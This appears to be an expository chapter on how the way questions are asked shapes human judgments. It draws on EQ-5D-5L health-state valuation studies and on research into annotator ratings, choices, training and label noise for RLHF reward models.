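The value is what the person would report if the way of asking made no difference. The method effect is the push that one way of asking gives to the answer, and the error is random and averages out to zero. If many people judge the same thing by two methods, the value cancels and the errors shrink, which leaves

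average answer 1 − average answer 2 = method effect 1 − method effect 2

So a second method reveals the difference between the two effects, but not the size of either one. Suppose response A is longer than response B. Ratings put A 0.1 points behind, while choices put it 0.3 points ahead on the same scale. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | True difference (A − B) | Effect of rating | Effect of choosing | Ratings show | Choices show |
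|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favours long responses | −0.1 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Rating penalises long responses | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Both favour long responses, choosing more so | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

A is better in the second row and worse in the other two, and we couldn't learn which row is true by collecting more data with the same two methods. A third method would add a third unknown effect, and if its result agreed with the choices, that might only be because the two had the same bias. Averaging the two results gives +0.1, which in every row is further from the truth than the more accurate of the two results. Averaging helps most when the two effects are in opposite directions, but a developer seldom knows whether they are.

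### Valuing 3,125 states of health

Health economists have used two methods to ask large samples of the public about their values. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5), so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states, from 11111 to 55555. Health agencies need a utility for each state to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. EuroQol, the foundation that develops the questionnaire, has a standard interview for estimating these utilities. *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes this interview.

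*Improving the Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L by Introducing Quality Control* (Ramos-Goñi, 2018) describes the main question, which is a version of the time trade-off. The respondent compares some number of years in full health (Life A) with ten years in the health state being valued (Life B), and the software adjusts the length of Life A until they can't choose between the two. If that happens at five years, the state has a value of 5/10, or 0.5. If the respondent would rather die at once than live for ten years in the state, the software adds ten healthy years to the start of Life B and subtracts 10 from the length of Life A before dividing. Indifference at five years then gives (5 − 10)/10, or −0.5.

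Each respondent practises on an example, life in a wheelchair, and then values ten states. Next, they see seven pairs of states and choose the better state in each. The choices don't mention how long anyone lives, so they can't show where a state lies between full health and death. Values that come from choices alone have an arbitrary zero and unit, as Bradley-Terry scores do.

### Fitting one model to both

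Analysts can combine time trade-off answers and choices in a hybrid model. The model has 20 main numbers, one for each level below "no problems" on each dimension, and a state's value is 1 minus the numbers that apply to it. In Hong Kong, for example, slight problems with mobility lower a state's value by 0.109, so state 21111, which has no other problems, is worth 0.891. The model treats each time trade-off answer as the state's value plus random error. For a choice, it multiplies the difference between the two states' values by a scale factor and puts the result into the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. If two states are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and the factor is 5, the result is 1, and the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose the better state. Analysts then find the 20 numbers and the scale factor that make all the answers together most probable.

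The scale factor lets the two methods differ only in their units. Stolk and colleagues accept that this is an assumption. They point out that perfect agreement is unlikely because people weigh health against time in one task and one health problem against another in the other. They defend the hybrid model by arguing that if both methods capture something important and neither does so perfectly, it makes sense to use all the data.

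More data make the estimates more precise. In *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, all the estimates in the hybrid models were statistically significant, which wasn't true of either method alone. But time trade-off answers gave more weight to extreme problems with self-care than with mobility, while choices gave more weight to mobility. The hybrid models also gave more weight to mobility. That may be correct, but the models can't show whether it is, because they treat the disagreement between the methods as random error. *An EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Vietnam* checked that the two methods made similar predictions before combining them.

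Combining methods can be contentious, as it was in England. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) fitted a hybrid model to the answers of 996 people. Reviewers criticised the interviews and the model, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, did not adopt the values. A new study of the whole UK, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), dropped the choices, partly because of doubts about how to interpret a hybrid model. NICE has used the resulting values since August 2026. Other countries still combine the methods, as *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* did.

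Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both sets of values to the same 7,169 people. The overall averages were nearly identical, at 0.891 with the new values and 0.885 with the old, but among people who described their health as very bad they were 0.243 with the new and 0.313 with the old. A treatment that gave such people a year in full health would therefore appear about 10 per cent more valuable under the new set. The two studies also differed in their respondents, interviews and models, so this doesn't show that the choices were at fault. Cheng and colleagues note that no external gold standard exists to settle which set is more accurate.

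### Showing people the order they have implied

People may not remember their first valuation by the time they reach the tenth. After the last one, a screen called the feedback module lists the ten states in the order the respondent's answers imply, with ties side by side. The respondent clicks on any state that seems out of place. The idea, according to OHE, a health economics institute in London, is that people should understand how researchers interpret their choices.

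EuroQol judges the feedback module mainly by logical inconsistencies, where someone gives a higher value to a state that is worse on at least one dimension and better on none. Wong, Shah and colleagues tested the module on about 400 people each in the Netherlands and Hong Kong in *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module*. The share of respondents with an inconsistency fell from 17.8 to 10.6 per cent in the Netherlands and from 31.8 to 22.3 per cent in Hong Kong.

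But the software doesn't ask for a new value. Analysts leave out the flagged answers, which would reduce inconsistencies even if people flagged answers at random, because a missing answer can't contradict another. Data from a later Hong Kong study with 1,014 respondents can be used to test whether people flagged at random. In Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2017), *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module*, 58 people had one inconsistent state and removed exactly one of their ten answers. Random choices would have cleared the inconsistency in at most about a fifth of these cases, since people had to remove one of the two conflicting answers. Of the 58, 38 (66 per cent) cleared it, so people could mostly find the mistake.

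Of the 287 people with an inconsistency, 195 still had one after the review, including 140 who removed no answers. The review also led 193 people to remove answers that contained no logical inconsistency. They may have spotted errors that a logical check can't detect, such as valuing severe pain above severe depression when they meant the opposite, or simply changed their minds. About 41 per cent of people with post-secondary education removed an answer, compared with 25 per cent of those with no more than primary schooling, so the final data contain more uncorrected mistakes from less educated people.

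The removals made little difference to the values. They lowered the predicted value of the worst state from −0.80 to −0.86 and barely changed most other predictions. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) also found no significant change in average values, although 40 of 100 respondents removed at least one answer and the share with an inconsistency fell from 13 to 6 per cent.

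We would expect this if the review mainly removes random error. A method effect can leave the order of the states intact. For example, the software takes more steps to reach a high value than a moderate one, so someone in a hurry may stop too early and undervalue every mild state. If three mild states worth 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93 get values of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, their order on the screen still looks right.

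The review would be a form of triangulation only if the screen also showed choices that contradict the values. The standard interview isn't well suited to this, because the software takes the choice pairs from a separate list and respondents seldom judge the same states by both methods. The German study tried asking people to rank all ten states with cards before valuing them, but this took about ten minutes, many found it too difficult, and EuroQol decided against it.

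### Checking the interviewers

The software records every click and its timing, which revealed the problem with people in a hurry. The records also showed that interviewers were skipping steps. In the first Spanish study, 11 of the 32 interviewers never recorded a value below zero, and many hadn't shown respondents the part of the question that allows one. In this case, knowing how people reached their answers was more useful than having a second set of answers.

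EuroQol responded with a quality-control programme, which Ramos-Goñi, Oppe and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Control Process for EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies*, evaluated. The software flags an interview for any of four violations:

- The interviewer doesn't show the worse-than-dead part of the wheelchair example.
- The interviewer spends less than three minutes on the example.
- The respondent finishes all ten valuations in less than five minutes.
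- The respondent values the worst state at least 0.5 above the state they valued lowest.

If four of a new interviewer's first ten interviews are flagged, the researchers discard all ten and retrain the interviewer. If it happens again, the interviewer leaves the team. The table compares the first studies in two countries with later ones that used the programme.

| | Spain, before | Spain, after | Netherlands, before | Netherlands, after |
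|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with a violation | 87% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Respondents with an inconsistency | 48.3% | 25.1% | 43.9% | 19.5% |
| Average time on the example | 132 s | 661 s | 433 s | 368 s |
| Interviewers | 32 | 7 | 21 | 6 |
| Training | Half a day | Three days | One day | One day |

Violations fell partly because the programme monitored for them and discarded the work of interviewers who kept committing them. Inconsistencies are a better test, but the two periods also differed in other ways. The later studies used new interviewers, added three practice states and a prompt to confirm each answer, and recruited whoever was convenient instead of filling quotas. In Spain, interviewers also trained for much longer.

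Ramos-Goñi and colleagues argue that at least part of the improvement must come from the programme, since the Dutch results improved with no extra training. But the share of Dutch interviews with a violation fell by only 12 percentage points, while the share of respondents with an inconsistency fell by 24. Even if every prevented violation would have produced an inconsistent respondent, preventing them can't explain the whole improvement. Weekly feedback may have improved the interviews in ways the flags don't measure, or much of the improvement may have come from the practice states and the different respondents. A trial that randomly assigned interviewers to work with or without feedback would show more clearly how much the feedback contributed.

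### What happens without an interviewer?

All these results come from conversations with trained interviewers, which labelling jobs don't have. The interviewer can work remotely, though. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) conducted 1,102 of its 1,200 interviews by video, and *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* found no difference in quality between digital and in-person interviews.

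Leaving people alone with the software makes more difference. In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, only 2.8 per cent of online answers rated a state as worse than death, compared with 23 to 24 per cent in the main face-to-face samples, although people reached the worse-than-death part of the question about equally often in both. We can't tell from this difference alone which answers are right, since an interviewer might nudge people towards rating states as worse than death. But *A time trade-off study to determine health-state utilities of transplant recipients* cites earlier comparisons in which unassisted answers were of lower quality. That study gave its online respondents an instruction video and a practice question, and still had to exclude a relatively high proportion of responses.

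The feedback module may also depend on an interviewer. German interviewers reported that some respondents needed strong encouragement to review their answers. An annotator paid per item would have even less reason to do so.

### AI datasets with ratings and choices

The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* used both methods. They rated two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the annotators had just given the ratings and may have wanted to be consistent.

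Even when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined judgments favoured one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* takes this as a sign that choices can pick up finer differences than ratings, but guessing could produce the same result. Annotators could not choose a tie, and the researchers combined only the three most similar of the three to five judgments of each pair. Suppose every annotator sees no difference and clicks "slightly better" for a random side. With three annotators, all three will pick the same side 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise the average rounds to zero, which means no preference. With four, at least three will agree 62.5 per cent of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the combined judgment will always favour one response.

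The researchers also trained reward models on each kind of data separately and on both together, starting from the same language model. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring how much better | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled by how much better | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices, ignoring how much better | 92.7 |
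| Ratings, then scaled choices | 93.7 |

Using both kinds of data gave the best score, but it was only 0.7 points better than using ratings alone. That difference is about 20 of the benchmark's 2,985 items and could be due to chance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that training on ratings first gives the reward model a better starting point for learning from choices, but the extra round of training may also have helped in itself. To separate these two explanations, the researchers could have trained another model on choices in two rounds.

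Annotators also explained their choices in writing, but this third kind of data didn't help. A model that learned to write such an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1, while a version that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0.

Later projects have used ratings and choices for other purposes. *JudgmentBench* compared their accuracy, and the study of Chinese paintings used choices to set the order and ratings to set the scale. No AI dataset appears to include the last step of triangulation, in which annotators see where their own ratings and choices conflict and decide what to do about it.

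### A review screen for annotators

Software could handle this step without an analyst. An annotator would first rate single responses, then choose between pairs of the same responses on another day. At the end of the batch, the software would show again each pair in which the annotator had rated one response higher but chosen the other, and ask, "You rated A higher but chose B. Which do you prefer now?" The annotator would answer A, B or "no difference" and give a short reason.

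The software should keep the original answers so the developer can see which way people changed their minds. It should also mix in an equal number of pairs on which the ratings and choices agreed. Annotators often change their answers merely because they see a pair again, and these extra pairs would show how often that happens. The screen shouldn't suggest that either answer was a mistake, because that suggestion could become an anchor.

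To estimate what this would cost in a job with 100,000 choices, suppose annotators earn $15 an hour and take two minutes per choice. Each label then costs $0.50, and the whole job costs $50,000. Assume also that rating a single response takes one minute, that reviewing a pair takes two because people have to read it again, and that ratings and choices pick opposite winners in 14.2 per cent of pairs. That last figure comes from Bansal and colleagues, who had different people use the two methods.

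| Design | Extra hours | Extra cost | Share of the original budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every choice at the German pace | 562 | $8,400 | 17% |
| Ratings and review for 5,000 pairs | 214 | $3,200 | 6% |
| Ratings and review for all 100,000 pairs | 4,280 | $64,200 | 128% |

The first row copies the feedback module, with no second method. German respondents took 3.37 minutes to review ten answers, or about 20 seconds each. Labellers would probably need longer, because a health state is described in five short lines and a chatbot's response may fill a page.

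The second row is the most practical. It requires 10,000 ratings (167 hours) and a review of 710 conflicts and 710 other pairs (47 hours). With 710 conflicts, the developer could estimate to within about 4 percentage points how often people side with their original choice. The written reasons might be even more useful. If people often abandon a choice because length had impressed them, the developer can change the instructions before the next batch. However, the other 95,000 labels would remain unchanged.

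Before paying for any of this, a developer should find out whether revised answers are better or only more consistent. Some of the pairs could include a dominated option, so that the right answer is known. If annotators change more wrong answers to right ones than right answers to wrong ones, the review is improving the labels. The developer could also train one reward model without the labels that annotators abandoned and another without the same number of labels picked at random. If the two models perform equally well, the review has not added anything useful for training the reward model.

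## Can training and better-worded questions improve the labels?

A review screen comes after annotators have answered, but developers can also prepare them beforehand, as decision analysts do when they explain what a swing weighting question means. The most direct test of this for RLHF is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), in which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways to bring people's choices closer to what a training algorithm assumes about them.

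### Partial return and regret

Participants watched pairs of short journeys in a computer game and chose one from each pair. In the game, a van drives around a grid of streets. Each move subtracts 1 point and each coin adds 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Most of the journeys stopped after three moves, before the van had reached the destination.

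To learn from these choices, an algorithm needs an assumption about what people compare. The usual assumption is that they compare partial return, the total reward collected in the part shown. The main alternative is regret, how far the moves shown have lowered the best final score the van could reach.

Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, so its best possible score is 50 − 5, or 45. On path A it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. On path B it drives three moves towards the destination.

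| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | −2 − 8 + 50 = 40 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 40 = 5 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

A has the higher partial return and B has the lower regret. The logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model implies that 73 in 100 people will choose A if they compare partial returns, and 99 in 100 will choose B if they compare regret. An algorithm that assumes people compare partial returns could then wrongly infer from the choices of B that people dislike coins.

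The distinction hardly matters when an annotator judges one complete response to one prompt, but it matters more when the annotator sees only part of a conversation or of an AI agent's work. For example, a chatbot that asks a clarifying question has not yet completed the user's task, but asking may have been the best possible move.

### Showing, training and asking

All participants began by learning the game's rules and points. The table shows how often their choices matched the target assumption, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

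| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the first experiment, people saw each path's partial return or regret on the screen but weren't told to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these quantities would already know the reward and wouldn't need people's choices.

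Training is more practical. People learned to calculate the relevant quantity, which the researchers called the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". They practised on pairs of paths, with an explanation after each answer, and then judged 50 new pairs without feedback. When the new pairs came from a spaceship game instead, training still worked for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to work out the answer.

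The third intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the other two groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices towards partial return, but the question about decisions had no clear effect. Even the effect of the outcomes question is uncertain, because the statistical test treated more than 400 choices as independent when they came from nine people per group. The researchers had also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

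A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. One new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, including by luck, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret. Developers should therefore test a reworded question on a few annotators before using it.

### Did the rewards improve?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned rewards from the choices and checked how often a van following those rewards drove almost perfectly. Showing the quantities generally helped. But pairs in which one path ended early made up 46 per cent of the data from people who saw partial returns, and only 21 per cent of the control group's. Learning under partial return depends on such pairs, so the comparison wasn't quite fair.

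The later experiments gave every group the same pairs. Training people to use regret led to better rewards, but training them to use partial return in the original game did not, even though their choices matched the assumption much more closely. This was probably because too few pairs included a path that ended early. If both paths last three moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the choice unchanged. But each move would then earn 1 point instead of costing 1, so the van would score highest by driving around forever. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, learning under partial return improved for every group.

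Rewards also improved after training for a new game and after the question about decision-making, although people's choices had not clearly moved towards regret in either case. Either the interventions improved the choices in some way that the match with regret doesn't measure, or the results from nine or ten people are too noisy to show which intervention worked.

### Does training replace people's judgment?

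One objection to training is that people who learn to answer as an algorithm assumes are no longer giving their own judgment. In the training experiment, the final question asked which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, so answering well meant calculating correctly rather than expressing a preference. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), agreement with the regret rule averaged 6.3, but people who learned the partial-return rule rated it only 4.2 on average. Some of them were evidently giving answers they didn't endorse.

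Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. They point out that winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying a ticket is a poor decision. Someone can answer one question about outcomes and another about decisions without changing their values, and the two answers together reveal more than either alone.

The experiments can't test this reply, because the researchers told participants what things in the game, such as coins, were worth. There is no such list of points for a letter of condolence, so if annotators choose differently after training, the developer can't tell whether the training changed their values or only how they express them. On Coyne's account, it is acceptable to risk changing annotators' values when they stand in for the designers. If their role is to decide what counts as harmful, telling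 them how to decide would defeat the purpose. Telling them whether to judge the outcome or the decision seems less intrusive than telling them how much politeness is worth.

Developers could also change the algorithm to fit how people already judge, instead of training them. In the later control groups of the original game, choices matched regret about 69 per cent of the time and partial return about 54 per cent, so regret was closer to how people judged without training. Partial return is still attractive because it is simpler to learn from.

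### What annotators expect the AI to do next

Regret is calculated as if the AI will act perfectly after the part shown. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that annotators instead use their own beliefs about what the AI can do. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who trusts the car's driving prefers the cliff road. If training then produces a car that takes the cliff road but steers badly, it may go over the edge.

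They prove a limit on the damage in a simple setting, where preferences contain no random error and the AI learns a separate action for each situation. If the annotator misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained AI loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, a 1-point mistake could lead to a loss of up to 10 points, though the loss will often be much smaller.

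One simulation varied how often an agent made a random move and how often a simulated annotator thought it did. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.36 on average if the annotator knew this and −8.45 if the annotator thought it was perfect. Underestimating the agent lowered its score more. A perfect agent scored 7.92 with an annotator who thought it was perfect and at most 3.49 with one who didn't. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. An agent that made random moves 10 per cent of the time scored 3.11 when the annotator thought it was perfect and 1.47 when the annotator knew how often its moves were random.

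Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect people's choices. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the law, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. Everyone compared 15 pairs of legal journeys, with one faster and one more cautious journey in each pair. After exclusions, the analysis covered 46 people per group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious roughly 65% of the time. Neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video.

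The experiment changed beliefs without correcting them, since neither video was a representative sample of a real car's driving. Nobody trained a car on the answers, so the evidence that correct beliefs produce a better AI comes only from the simulation. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about known limitations and showing them unselected examples of the current model's behaviour between batches. Showing annotators only the model's successes would manipulate them. Some older evidence suggests that people can learn from examples. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), instant feedback on how an AI answered questions about images made people about 13 percentage points more accurate at predicting its behaviour.

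This could matter when annotators compare the first steps of two coding agents, where one begins a full rewrite and the other patches a single file. The rewrite is the better start only if the agent can finish it, and an annotator who last used such an agent a year ago may be too pessimistic about whether it can.

### A preview of what may vary

Annotators can also prepare by learning what kinds of differences to expect. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, told students what levels each attribute could take before showing them any options. For example, before choosing between two beach holidays, students read that the water could be anything from very cold to very warm. They didn't learn how warm it was at either destination, so they couldn't pick a favourite in advance. Other students read only what each attribute meant.

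The researchers then changed something that shouldn't affect the choice. In one study, the page had pictures of either dollar bills or clouds, meant to draw attention to price or comfort. In another, students chose either which of two bookings to keep or which to cancel. The other two studies added a third hotel that was clearly worse than one of the original two, which usually makes that original hotel more popular. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share choosing the option it was expected to favour.

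| Irrelevant change | Students | Effect without preview | Effect with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar bills or clouds on the page | 68 | +36 | −21 |
| Keep one booking or cancel one | 204 | +20 | +3 |
| A clearly worse third hotel | 105 | +24 | −7 |
| The same, but students list the features themselves | 169 | +20 | +3 |

Carlson and Bond think that people form likes and dislikes as they read about the levels, and that having these opinions makes them less susceptible to context. The pattern is consistent across the studies, but only the first provided strong enough evidence on its own that the preview changed the effect.

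But the preview may itself influence choices. When there were only two hotels, 55 per cent of students without the preview and 82 per cent with it chose the one that would later dominate the third. That difference is larger than the effect the preview was supposed to remove. There was almost no difference when students made their own lists (56 and 58 per cent), so this method may be safer for people who know the subject.

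### How previews differ from guidelines and practice

Labelling guidelines usually explain what makes a response good, and practice items give annotators feedback on whether they chose correctly. Both can increase agreement with the developer, but they also teach annotators the developer's standard. A preview of the next batch only describes the range of responses. For example, it might note that they run from one sentence to two pages, that some cite sources and that some contain factual errors. A preview may also anchor annotators less than a worked example, because it doesn't present any response as the model to copy.

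Telling annotators the range of responses might also help them rate single responses, much as seeing a second dictionary helped the students in Hsee's experiment. No one appears to have tried this for AI feedback. A developer could ask half of the annotators which response to keep and the other half which to discard, then test whether showing them this range first brings the two sets of choices closer together.

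### Criteria, reasons and discussion

Explicit criteria can raise agreement considerably. In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) had 15 experienced annotators judge pairs of responses to 20 queries. One group just chose the response they preferred. A second group assessed each response against five general points before choosing, and a third first answered four to eight yes-or-no questions written for the specific query.

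| Before choosing | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 71% | 0.04 |
| Five general points | 80% | 0.32 |
| Questions written for the query | 86% | 0.52 |

The 71 per cent agreement appears to be barely above chance. The detailed results are consistent with groups of five annotators, with agreement measured as the share who sided with the majority. Five people tossing coins would average 69 per cent on that measure. The questions clearly made choices more uniform, and annotators chose the response that passed more of them in 89 per cent of cases. But the study didn't test whether the choices were more accurate. If the questions left out something important, annotators might have agreed on the wrong response.

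*RubricBench* (2026) measured people's accuracy by comparing their choices with the dataset's preference labels. Their choices matched the labels 92 per cent of the time with criteria written by humans and 61 per cent with criteria generated by a model. Poor criteria may therefore reduce accuracy, or may just help much less than good ones. We can't tell which, because the study had no group without criteria.

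In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers recovered the intended order of quality better by choosing between documents than by scoring them against rubrics. This seems to be evidence against using criteria, but a follow-up weakens it. Better documents were usually longer, so the researchers had lawyers judge 300 pairs in which they had reversed which document was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the lawyers' original accuracy from 66.9 per cent to about 56, close to the rubrics' 54.2. Length may be part of quality in legal work, though, and the rubric scores may have depended on it too. The study also tested rubrics only as a replacement for choosing. Yang and colleagues suggest trying a version in which lawyers read the criteria and then choose.

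People can still interpret the same criterion differently. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a rubric required a guide cane to have "sections that are a white color". Its designer meant that any white section was enough, but another annotator required at least two. Practice items with feedback could expose this kind of misunderstanding before labeling begins.

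There is less evidence about written reasons. De Langis and colleagues asked annotators why they preferred a response, for example because it was more accurate or more concise. The link between reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed, but perhaps only because careful people both reread and agree. To find out whether reasons help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to write one before choosing, after choosing or not at all.

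Discussion can raise agreement by leading annotators to drop distinctions they made when working alone. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) had people label sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate over several rounds, as the researchers refined the task. Working alone, half of the annotators labelled certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic". As a group, they labelled the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic and never used that middle label. Developers who want annotators to discuss difficult cases should therefore record each person's choice before the discussion and the group's decision after it.

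## Do reward models learn preferences or traces of the labelling procedure?

Some labels will reflect how they were collected rather than what annotators value, however carefully developers train annotators and word the question. Any resulting pattern, such as long responses winning more often than they deserve, is a labelling artifact. Reward models learn from the labels alone, so the harm depends on whether the errors are random or correlate with a feature of the responses.

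### Random errors shrink the lead

Suppose annotators would choose A over B with probability p, but slips and misclicks reverse a share e of the labels at random. The probability that a label favours A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term counts choices of A that are recorded correctly, and the second counts choices of B that are recorded as A. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.3, the result is 0.56 + 0.06, or 62 per cent. The formula equals ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so errors move every probability towards ½, but A stays ahead as long as e is below ½.

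| Labels reversed | A wins | Score difference | Labels needed to be as sure that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 1 times |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 times |

Buying more labels can confirm who won, but it doesn't restore the lost score difference.

### A shared pull can reverse the winner

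Now suppose the errors are systematic. Annotators choose as if each response had a score of u + bf, where u is its value to them, f measures some feature and b is how much each unit of f adds to the score. If B is 200 words longer than A and every 100 words add 0.3, the extra length adds 0.6 to B's score. If A is worth 0.4 more to them, B still scores higher by 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and annotators choose it 55 per cent of the time.

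The reward model learns u + bf, and more labels only help it to learn this more precisely.

A reward model can learn a labelling bias only if the bias is tied to a feature it can detect in the response. If software randomises positions, a bias towards the left-hand response only adds noise, because the text doesn't show where the response appeared. The model can learn biases towards length, formatting and flattery because these are all in the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same distinction to annotators under strain. The effects of intermittent strain would average out, but a lasting shift in one direction would remain even if every annotator worked independently.

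*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that no analysis of choices alone can separate u from bf when annotators share the pull. The table shows why, using two annotators and a feature worth either 0 or 0.6.

| | Real value of the feature | Pull on annotator 1 | Pull on annotator 2 | Total effect on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is worthless | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.3 |
| Length is worth having | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 and 0.3 |

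Both rows produce the same choices. The labels do show that the first annotator favours length by 0.6 more than the second, but not how much either should favour it. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision.

### An experiment with reversed labels

Wu studied random errors by deliberately reversing labels in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. The reward models had 86 million or 2 billion parameters. The margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. On average, it fell by half when Wu reversed 16.3 per cent of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6 per cent for the larger one.

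The formula above implies that the margin on close pairs should halve at 25 per cent, and sooner on one-sided pairs. The smaller model therefore behaved roughly as expected, while the larger one was less affected. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

A smaller margin does no harm in itself when a developer only wants to know which response is best. The relevant measure is then accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Accuracy fell slowly at first.

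| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 0.15 |

The loss of 0.9 points is the net result of larger changes in both directions. If 11.3 per cent of the pairs changed order, about 6.1 per cent must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs.

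Wu also reversed 30 per cent of the labels, chosen by the size of the margin. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model ranked 40 per cent of test pairs differently. Reversing those with the largest margins changed only 23 per cent. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what the model learns, even though getting a clear case wrong seems the worse mistake. However, the experiment exaggerates the danger because Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas annotators who can't decide between two close responses will guess, and about half of their guesses will be right.

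To test how this affects a chatbot, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used best-of-n, in which a reward model picks the response it scores highest. The clean reward model then scored the selected responses. Choosing with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, while choosing with the model trained on 50 per cent reversed labels raised it by about zero. But each reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. This would happen even if the scores were random numbers, because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer therefore can't use a rising reward score as evidence that responses are improving.

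### Why artificial errors say little about annotators

Wu's experiment measures how a given number of errors affects reward models. Neither the experiment nor the missed swaps in the choice blindness study show how many errors people make.

The figures of 16.3 and 32.6 per cent also aren't safe limits for a real dataset, because HH-RLHF already contained errors before Wu added more. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10 to 15 per cent, based on the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes about which response was better, the rate would be nearer 25 per cent, but some were probably differences of taste.

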